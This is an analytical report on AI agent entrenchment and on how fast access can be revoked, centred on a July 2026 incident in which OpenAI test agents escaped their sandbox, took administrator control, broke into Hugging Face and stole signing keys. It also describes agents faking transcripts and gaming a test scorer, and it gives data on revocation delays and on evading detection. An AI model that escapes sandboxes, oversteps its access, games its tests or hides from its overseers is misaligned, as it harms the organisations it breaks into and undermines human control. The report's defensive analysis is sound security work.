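The argument about defenders has held up better. Rohlf expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, and Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, thinks it has so far. Saxe says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that defenders have used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs. Each flaw that defenders fix leaves fewer machines for an AI to take over.

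Getting the weights out is another obstacle, because the files are large and some companies guard them closely. In May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI each required two people to approve access to their weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

But a machine's owner can switch off an AI only if they know it is there and want it gone. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run an AI are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train one. They describe a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while giving the firm false logs. The model's developer doesn't control the machines, and the firm sees nothing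 wrong. The agent can keep running without copying itself elsewhere because the firm keeps paying for the machines.

If the owner refuses to act or nobody can reach them, the authorities would have to force a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to such a system quickly. Even if they did, the data centre might keep running on on-site backup power, as data centres did in two recent events after losing their grid connection.

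### Clumsy first attempts

The final premise is that defenders will get practice. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the 2026 incidents support this, because the public learned of rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Saxe agrees that agents are not very stealthy, although they can now carry out every stage of a cyberattack, and adds that their stealth could improve within a year.

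Defenders have tightened some controls in response. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses that Rein found. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside experts work inside the companies, and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to use independent auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see.

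Warnings do not always lead to a working fix, though. METR's May report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Saxe says that OpenAI had detected two earlier breakouts from its test environment and believed it had solved the problem before a third breakout reached Hugging Face.

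Kapoor and Narayanan still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they now admit that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking. They now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep pace with the agents' abilities only if companies invest enough in it.

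Learning from failures is also limited because defenders learn only from the attempts they notice. An agent that hid its actions well would not be among METR's 44 incidents. The agents that were noticed may also have had little reason to hide. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. One of the main differences was that the agents did not treat people as obstacles. Their carelessness is therefore weak evidence about an AI that expected people to revoke its access and planned around them.

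### Whether defenders can see what the AI does

The case for the defenders depends most on its first premise, that an AI's actions leave visible traces. A circuit breaker cannot count accounts that never appear in its data, and an owner will not switch off a machine that seems to be working normally. The calculation about noise is just as sensitive to this premise. If an AI could cut the chance that each action draws a response from 0.1% to 0.01%, its chance of taking 5,000 actions without a response would rise from under 1% to 61%.

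Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, even though they moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents.

An AI might also tamper with the evidence. Futurism describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase traces of how it had reached its answer. Rein therefore urges companies to treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record its actions as carefully as any other critical part of their security.

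Catching the maintenance agent would depend largely on where the company keeps its logs. If the agent's job includes managing them, it could create a second account on Saturday and delete the log entry before anyone returns to work. If the company also sends a copy of the logs to a separate system that the agent can't access, that copy will still have the entry on Monday.

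## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of the race

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, made themselves administrators of systems they were only supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face. People revoked the agents' access, but agents later got some of it back.

In the incident, agents first took over an internal OpenAI service, which the company shut down and rebuilt. They then broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off after a weekend. Finally, agents spread through OpenAI's research systems until the company stopped the tests.

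Most of what is known about the timing comes from the companies. OpenAI's technical report includes a table of events in UTC, and the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account, written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI excluded the third round from the scope of their work.

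### What OpenAI was testing

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of the tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model at OpenAI, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% may be impossible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

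OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. It let the agents install software from an internal package service and gave many of them the same credential for it. It also turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Agents had begun misusing the package service in May, during training runs. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and agents came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, but the first withdrawal of access that OpenAI describes came 40 days later.

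### Round one: the package service

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents used a flaw in the package service to make themselves administrators. Thirteen minutes later, at 20:28, they created their first backup credential, an administrator account of their own. They created another at 20:37. By 29 June, they had also installed add-ons that let them keep running commands on the service.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, after agents scanned the internal network. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept control of the service for another eight days.

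The agents sent so much traffic that the service crashed late on 4 July. While repairing it, responders found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on 6 July, a rebuilt service was running without the shared credential or the flaw that the agents had used.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online. They may have needed much less time, because OpenAI had paused some of its tests. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before agents reached the internet.

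After OpenAI replaced the whole service, including the accounts and messages on it, these agents returned by finding a different flaw that nobody had known about, not through a hidden foothold. As in FlipIt, the defender took back the whole resource in one move, and the attacker had to break in again. The eviction succeeded, but it kept the agents out for two days at most.

The rebuild could not remove anything the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had become much more likely to share data with each other without permission. The agents that started on 7 July had no stolen credentials, but their training had probably made them more likely to look for shared channels and ways out.

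### Round two: Hugging Face

Agents had set up a new message board by the evening of 8 July. The next day, they obtained year-long tokens for the package service but failed to use them to gain administrator access. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

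At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents got one of Hugging Face's production servers to reveal its own credentials. They ran their first command on a production server at 16:07. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and the IT company noze summarized the main times from that reconstruction in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

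| Time on 11 July (UTC) | Time since first command | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| 16:07 | – | First command on a Hugging Face server |
| 19:53 | 3 h 46 min | Full control of one machine, from which agents built self-restarting footholds on 11 |
| 21:23 | 5 h 16 min | A place on the company's internal network |
| 22:43 | 6 h 36 min | Administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together) |

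OpenAI's account puts the last step closer to midnight and says that the agents could at first only view the cluster's contents. Early on 12 July, they showed that they could also make changes. By OpenAI's count, they went from one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze, a setup error also helped them by giving a shared account administrator rights over several clusters, so one stolen credential gave access to all of them.

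The agents collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts, databases, code store and messaging system, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also copied a signing key and made their own tokens, which would still have worked if the stolen tokens had been revoked. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but did little with the access. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports, based on Hugging Face's account, that the only customer content they reached was solutions to test challenges in five datasets.

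Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with detecting the intrusion by connecting separate warning signs. According to Noze's summary, however, several of the company's security tools had produced alerts, but nothing raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face hasn't published the time at which it realised what was happening, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from detecting the attack and how much from deciding what to do about it.

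The company cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14, 46 hours after the first command and almost 58 hours after the agents obtained the first production server's credentials. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, in a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026).

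Hugging Face then removed the footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, closed the flaws and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached. It also began replacing others as a precaution. This was sensible because the full list of stolen credentials was hard to establish. The agents had scrambled much of what they sent out, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest only after working out how to decode the traffic. If the company had replaced only the secrets found by the simple search, the other three quarters would have kept working.

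As far as anyone has reported, this eviction held. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its software, and neither company describes agents getting back in after 13 July.

However, by then Hugging Face was facing much weaker opposition. It recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July and only 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, nearly 37 hours before the last recorded action. All 11 agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The researchers suspect an outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was.

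The agents still running made little effort to keep their access. One found that its Hugging Face token was invalid and told the others that this line of work could not continue. Another mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. A third considered making a new token to replace an expired one, but also decided to wait. Hugging Face's success is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared against hundreds of agents determined to keep their access.

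### Round three: OpenAI's own systems

At 08:46 on 13 July, a few hours before Hugging Face cut them off, agents broke into OpenAI's package service again. This time they stole its signing key and used it to make an administrator token. OpenAI did not notice. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. Earlier agents had left it there with the code for making tokens. The later agents made a token and became administrators. OpenAI notes that they did not need a hidden foothold because they could make a new administrator credential whenever they wanted.

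The closest the incident came to lasting entrenchment was on 19 July, when stolen access that had outlasted the agents that stole it passed to another model. But nobody had tried to revoke that access in the meantime. OpenAI had not detected the theft, so it had not replaced the key. OpenAI's only earlier revocation was on 5 July. Agents regained internet access within days of it and administrator access on 13 July, both times by breaking in through new flaws.

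OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual account activity at 12:03 that day. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a service where OpenAI stores credentials. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, although OpenAI does not describe agents using them to interfere with the tool. The agents took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, one of them solved its assigned challenge. Responders began stopping the tests three minutes later, and at 00:55 on 20 July they deleted the new account, which had existed for over eight hours.

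That account was one of many. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

The same day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. The programmer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

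Switching off the models took longer still. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, OpenAI found and stopped one last checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that was still running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed it because it did not have a complete list of where its models were running. Nothing suggests that the checkpoint had hidden itself or done anything wrong.

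### Where the time went

The time for each round runs from the first serious misuse of access to when people withdrew it. The totals are approximate, and the third is a minimum because OpenAI was still rebuilding its systems after it deleted the last account.

| Round | First serious misuse | Alarm | Access withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July, after 19:50 | About 9 days |
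| Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Time not published | 13 July, about 14:14 | About 2.4 days |
| OpenAI's research systems | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July, 00:55 | At least 6.7 days |

In the first round, OpenAI received an alarm within 28 hours, but the decision not to stop the run delayed the response by eight days. Once responders opened a security incident, they took the service down and had a new one running in less than five and a half hours. In the third round, detection took about 147 of the 160 hours.

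The agents' speed had little to do with the length of either delay. An intruder working at a human pace could also have created two accounts in nine days, or used a signing key that nobody had missed for six days. Their speed mattered more after the alarm on 19 July. The response took five and a half hours to reach the running tests, and in that time the agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine and made the new account. OpenAI has since set a half-hour limit for pausing tests after its most serious alarms when staff cannot rule out a real problem. If it had paused these tests that quickly, it would have prevented all three actions.

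Hugging Face's case is harder to judge. The company withdrew access faster than OpenAI did in either of the other rounds, but the attackers gained administrator access to several clusters on the first evening. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to notice the intrusion and respond within about six hours on a Saturday.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

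Many of the agents went to Hugging Face for a narrow reason: to look for clues about how their test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They held these flags back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it.

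Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions, had concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test, because the agents inferred that the company might host the solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, reached a slightly different conclusion. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30.

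These counts are rough. The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to classify it. They did not check the classifications in detail and could not rule out that the model had misled them. Still, Hugging Face and the researchers agree that the agents were trying to pass a test.

The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help other agents. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Others set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had shut down. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

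The group's work continued when individual agents stopped, because their notes and tools stayed on the board and new agents picked them up. On 19 July, a stolen key reached a different model in much the same way. This makes it harder to dismiss the incident on the grounds that no agent was trying to stay alive. An AI system organised like this could keep its access for a long time without any agent caring about its own survival. However, the group did depend on OpenAI to keep starting new runs.

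Most of the agents' deception was also aimed at the scorer. They developed ways to fake parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked output, all of it in small tests that were easy to spot. The researchers found many cases of agents reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about hiding from people. The agents did not ask people for help either. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered reporting what was happening, and none reported it.

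### What supporters of the entrenchment argument can claim

People who expect an AI to entrench itself can point out that these agents created backup access quickly and often, even though they had no plan to survive revocation. They made two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining control of the package service, built self-restarting footholds on 11 Hugging Face machines and stole signing keys from both companies. Of the 100 agents whose motives the researchers classified, 66 showed a broader interest in getting infrastructure or credentials. Extra access is useful for almost any goal, so an AI does not need to want power or survival to start collecting it.

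The incident also supports the premise that defenders do not know everything an intruder has taken. OpenAI did not know about the stolen signing key, and Hugging Face had to decode disguised traffic to find most of the stolen secrets. The agents also had bases at other companies, so neither victim could remove every base alone. Hugging Face had to contact Modal to close off one base, and OpenAI had to get another company to remove stored files.

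It is harder to claim that the agents won the race, because people eventually removed every known foothold. The agents reached the first two of the four rungs of entrenchment, because their footholds survived restarts and they held backup credentials. There is no sign that they reached the third by copying their model elsewhere, and OpenAI's report describes no copying of model weights. A company's silence would be weak evidence by itself, but the agents also had little reason to copy the weights, since doing so would not have helped any of them with its test. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the incident about whether they could have done it.

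The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the footholds elsewhere were of limited use on their own. The program that agents installed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, but agents at OpenAI had to write those instructions. OpenAI could have ended the whole attack at any time by stopping the tests. It did not do so for a week because it did not know that the attack came from its own tests.

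### What supporters of the defenders can claim

The incident supports the premise that entrenchment is noisy. The agents' traffic crashed the package service, their network scan set off an alarm on 27 June, and their account activity set off another on 19 July. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered failed, according to Fortune (2026), and each failure was another chance for someone to notice the agents.

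But the traces an agent leaves help only when someone acts on them. OpenAI's responders understood much of what was happening on 27 June and let the run continue. Hugging Face's tools produced alerts, but together these did not provide a warning in time. In both cases the agents left traces, and the delay came from how people and systems handled them.

Defenders can also object that the test was unfair because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that an automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this question, but thought the missing hacking filters would probably have blocked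 many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. The objection is also limited because, as OpenAI's own report shows, research systems often run without the safeguards used for the public. AI companies run their newest models on these systems first. The conditions were bad for the defenders, but they were normal for a leading company's research environment.

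According to Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. This was lucky for the defenders, because agents with the same access could have run such commands for real and deleted machines or data. The company would then have had to restore its systems while still searching for footholds.

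### Would an AI that wanted to stay have done better?

An AI trying to survive revocation would have had reasons to do things that these agents did not do. It might have made new tokens as soon as Hugging Face revoked the old ones, or saved backup credentials. It would also have had good reason to hide a stolen signing key rather than leave it where anyone could find it.

On the other hand, a quieter AI would have had to give up much of what made these agents fast. They moved through Hugging Face in hours because hundreds of them tried different routes at once, shared whatever worked and paid little attention to the noise they made. To stay quiet, an AI would have needed to use fewer agents, send fewer messages and avoid attempts likely to fail. The under-13-hour climb is therefore good evidence of how fast a noisy attack can go, but it doesn't show that a stealthy one could match that speed.

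However, a stealthy AI might not have needed that speed. The agents that stole OpenAI's signing key on 13 July went unnoticed for six days, even though they barely tried to hide from people.

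## How long revocation takes, and whether central identity control shortens it

At OpenAI and Hugging Face, most of the known delay came before anyone tried to revoke the agents' access. Revoking access usually requires a single command, but it can take from a few seconds to several weeks to complete, depending on which credentials the intruder holds and whether the defenders know about all of them.

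### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Suppose the head of security disables the maintenance agent's account at noon on Monday. If the company uses Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, the agent can no longer get new access tokens, but its existing tokens may keep working. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports tests by the security company ERNW in which most services were stateless, so their tokens worked until they expired. Tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes, so the agent might keep its access until half past one.

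Many cloud keys have no expiry time, so an administrator has to delete them, and the deletion then has to reach every server that accepts them. Leon measured how long this takes for Google's API keys, which programs send with each request, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The deleted key kept working for almost 8 minutes in the shortest trial and almost 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16.

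Access also faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, apparently because the deletion reached some servers sooner than others. Meanwhile, Google's console displayed a message that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google closed Leon's report of the delay as "won't fix".

Large cloud systems can revoke keys faster than this. Google's own service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion. Leon also cites a researcher who found that keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, could still create new credentials for 4 seconds after deletion. A person can't do much in 4 seconds, but an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 40. In 23 minutes it could attempt 13,800, although many would fail.

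Microsoft has tried to shorten the delay with continuous access evaluation, a system of live signals that can end a session before its token expires. The table compares the delays with and without it.

| What the administrator does | How long access can continue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disables an account whose tokens nobody rechecks | Up to 60–90 minutes | ERNW |
| Disables an account whose tokens respond to live signals | Seconds to 5 minutes in tests; up to 15 minutes according to the provider | ERNW, Microsoft |
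| Changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to a day | Microsoft |
| Deletes a Google API key | 8–23 minutes | Leon |
| Deletes a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Deletes a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Deletes an AWS access key | About 4 seconds | Cited by Leon |

These samples are small and come from people testing the systems from outside. Leon notes that sending requests faster might have revealed a longer delay. But all the measured delays are far shorter than the days OpenAI and Hugging Face took, so for a single credential that the defenders know about, the time revocation takes to complete is rarely the main problem.

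### What live signals change

Before building continuous access evaluation, Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, which it says made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Each service could instead have checked the token with Entra ID on every request, but Microsoft considered that too expensive at its scale.

With live signals, Entra ID instead notifies a service of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account or resetting its password. The service then rejects the account's tokens even if they have not expired. ERNW tested eight such events on four Microsoft services, three times each. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes. When someone used a token from a forbidden network, all four services refused it immediately.

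But most of Microsoft's services do not use the signals. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 services and found that only 33, or about 4.5%, supported the signals. Those 33 include email, shared files and Teams, so the figure understates how much everyday office work is covered. But ERNW found no sign of support in the services the maintenance agent would use most, which manage Azure's cloud machines, storage and vault for secrets. Even where a service supports live signals, the program requesting a token determines whether that token will respond to them, and Microsoft's own programs often request tokens that do not.

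Coverage is narrower still for software identities, the accounts that programs and AI agents use. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, coverage is limited to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach email, files and other company data. Developers have to opt in. Managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles for a program, are excluded.

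An administrator can act quickly against a suspicious agent, but how soon the agent loses access depends on the service it uses. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks a software identity as compromised, which makes Entra ID revoke its access. An agent that reads the company's email through Microsoft Graph might therefore lose access within minutes. If the agent manages cloud machines, the company would probably have to wait for the agent's tokens to expire.

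That wait can matter. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an AI agent was taking data from Azure's vault for secrets five minutes after it began looking for a way in.

Because live signals can end a session early, Microsoft lets the tokens that respond to them last up to 28 hours, while NIST's draft guide recommends a limit of one hour. A stolen token stops working within minutes once someone reports the theft, but if nobody does, it can work for more than a day. ERNW found these longer lifetimes at only 7 of the 33 services, and a company can restore the shorter lifetime by requiring users to sign in again at set intervals.

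Removing only some of an agent's access may take longer than disabling the agent. Disabling the maintenance agent could stop the billing system, so the head of security might instead remove it from the group that is allowed to delete backups. Changes to group membership don't trigger a live signal, and Microsoft says they can take up to a day to take effect. For human users, an administrator can shorten that delay by revoking the user's sessions, which forces a new sign-in.

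### Why completion is the slow part

An intruder usually has more than one credential. Revocation is complete only when the last of them stops working, so for *n* credentials:

*completion* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Here *t*₁ is how long the first credential keeps working after the administrator acts, *t*₂ is the same for the second, and so on. If the maintenance agent has 999 tokens that expire within an hour and one key that nobody deletes, completing the revocation takes as long as the key lasts. Shortening the tokens' lifetime to five minutes would not shorten that time.

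In March 2026, intruders used a credential that had not been revoked to attack Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws. Many companies run Trivy automatically every time they build their own software. The intruders were probably a criminal group rather than an AI, but a credential would work the same way for an AI.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes an attack on the company's program Trivy. In late February, attackers exploited a setup error to steal a privileged token, which gave them access to the systems that build and release Trivy. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and rotated its credentials. On 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used credentials they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered 76 of the 77 published versions of a companion tool, so that companies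 would run the attackers' code without changing anything themselves. The code collected passwords, keys and tokens from those companies' systems.

The Trivy team contained this second attack, on 19 March, in about three hours, although one altered component remained available for around 12. On 22 March, three weeks after the first rotation, the attackers published more malicious copies through another distribution site and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua concluded that they had regained access after the team contained the second attack.

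Aqua and the Trivy maintainers explain the failed rotation slightly differently. Aqua says the rotation missed some credentials, which stayed valid. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says the rotation was not atomic, meaning the old credentials were not all revoked at once. The team replaced them over a few days, and during that time the attackers could have used an old token to read the new secrets, though the advisory does not establish that they did.

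The two explanations call for different remedies. A team that missed some credentials needs a better list. But even a complete list may not keep the new secrets from the intruder if the team replaces the old ones too gradually.

A simple model shows how much a gradual rotation can give away. Suppose a team replaces its credentials one at a time, in random order, and puts the new ones in a shared store. The intruder holds *r* old credentials that can read the store. Until the last of those *r* dies, the intruder can read every new secret that arrives there. On average, that gives the intruder this share of the other credentials' replacements:

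*r* / (*r* + 1)

An intruder with one such credential would get half of the replacements, and with four, 80%. Working faster helps only if the team finishes before the intruder looks, and an agent could check the store every few seconds. Revoking everything that can read the store before issuing new secrets helps more, because the intruder then gets none of them this way. But legitimate programs cannot read the store in the meantime either, so some will stop working.

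### Secrets that nobody replaces

Fear of breaking things also leads many teams to leave known secrets in place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly study by a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, explains that developers copy credentials into build systems, code and settings, and share them with other teams and suppliers. To replace a credential, a team has to update every copy, and missing one may cause an outage.

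In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked in public code and had been valid when it found them. It found that 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

The secrets from 2022 are also slow to stop working. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and only about 9% of those stopped working over the following year. If that rate continued, half of the secrets that work today would still be valid in about eight years.

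The study suggests that an agent that copied a long-lived key could often still use it years later, unless somebody went looking for that key. It does not show that 64% of revocations fail, because these figures mostly reflect secrets that nobody tried to revoke. Many owners probably never learned that their secret had leaked, and GitGuardian acknowledges that a working secret is not necessarily dangerous.

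An agent working inside a company would probably find many keys to copy. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32% of the private code repositories it monitored, compared with 6% of public ones. Developers seem to be less careful with code they do not expect outsiders to see.

Even a security-conscious organisation can have a key stolen and used for weeks. METR (2026) reported that an attacker stole one of its keys in March 2026. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal rented machine that held a key to METR's account with an AI company. A fault in the researcher's software disabled the login page, which exposed the machine to the internet for several days. The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credits, or nearly $30,000 a day. The key worked only for public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything else.

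METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large tests, so heavy use and odd error messages did not seem unusual. The AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

Once METR recognised the problem, it revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. The attacker had also added a separate login key to the machine, so if METR had replaced only the stolen key, the attacker could have logged in again and looked for its replacement.

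### The case for central identity control

METR already managed its staff's identities centrally, but the stolen key was on a personal machine outside that system. People who favour central identity control would say the remedy is to bring every credential into the system. Doing so should shorten the time it takes to complete revocation.

The most basic benefit of central identity control is an inventory. GitGuardian argues that a company should know which software identities exist, who owns each one and what it can access. The head of security could then see at once that the maintenance agent has an account, two keys and permission to create more, without asking every department whether it recognises them. An inventory also makes rotating a credential less risky, because it lists the programs that need the new one.

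A central service also gives the company a single switch that stops the agent from renewing any of its tokens. If those tokens are short-lived, finding them all matters less. Suppose the agent has hidden copies of 200 tokens around the company's network. If each lasts an hour, all 200 will be useless an hour after the switch, including any that nobody found. If they were long-lived keys, the security team would have to find all 200. In response to their incidents, Aqua Security moved away from long-lived tokens and METR shortened the lives of its credentials.

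Finally, the service can record what each identity created. Help Net Security, in an article based largely on GitGuardian's research, advises companies to check for new keys, accounts and roles after replacing an exposed credential, because intruders usually use these to keep their access. If the maintenance agent created a second account on Saturday, the record should link it to the first, so the team can disable both together.

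These benefits weaken the argument that the AI needs only one surviving foothold, because most footholds that depend on short-lived credentials expire without anyone having to find them. The remaining risk depends on the share of credentials that the service does not govern. Even a small share could be enough for an agent to keep its access if it knew where those credentials were.

Central control also takes years to build. A company has old software that cannot use short-lived tokens, suppliers with their own login systems, and employees who create keys on services the security team doesn't know about. Requiring new agents to use the central service from the start is easier than moving everything else to it. That requirement may be enough to control which credentials an agent is given, but the agent could still find others that the service doesn't manage.

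### When the intruder has the signing key

The strongest objection to central control is that it creates one extremely valuable target, the identity provider's signing key. An intruder who copies this key can keep making new tokens until the defenders replace it, even if they cancel existing tokens or disable the account the intruder first used.

This has already happened at Microsoft, one of the world's largest identity providers. In 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read officials' email, in the attack that NIST's draft guide cites. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens, the key also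 worked for company and government accounts. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Microsoft planned to retire the key but postponed doing so |
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest access to mailboxes that investigators identified |
| 15–16 June | The US State Department noticed unusual activity and told Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidated the stolen key |
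| 27 June | Microsoft cleared stored data in other systems to invalidate credentials derived from the key |

The group had at least 40 days of access before Microsoft invalidated the key, including nine days after the State Department saw the first signs. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary passwords or taken over someone's device, which would have been more common. Resetting the affected accounts would have been the right response to that kind of attack, but it was not enough to stop intruders who were using forged tokens.

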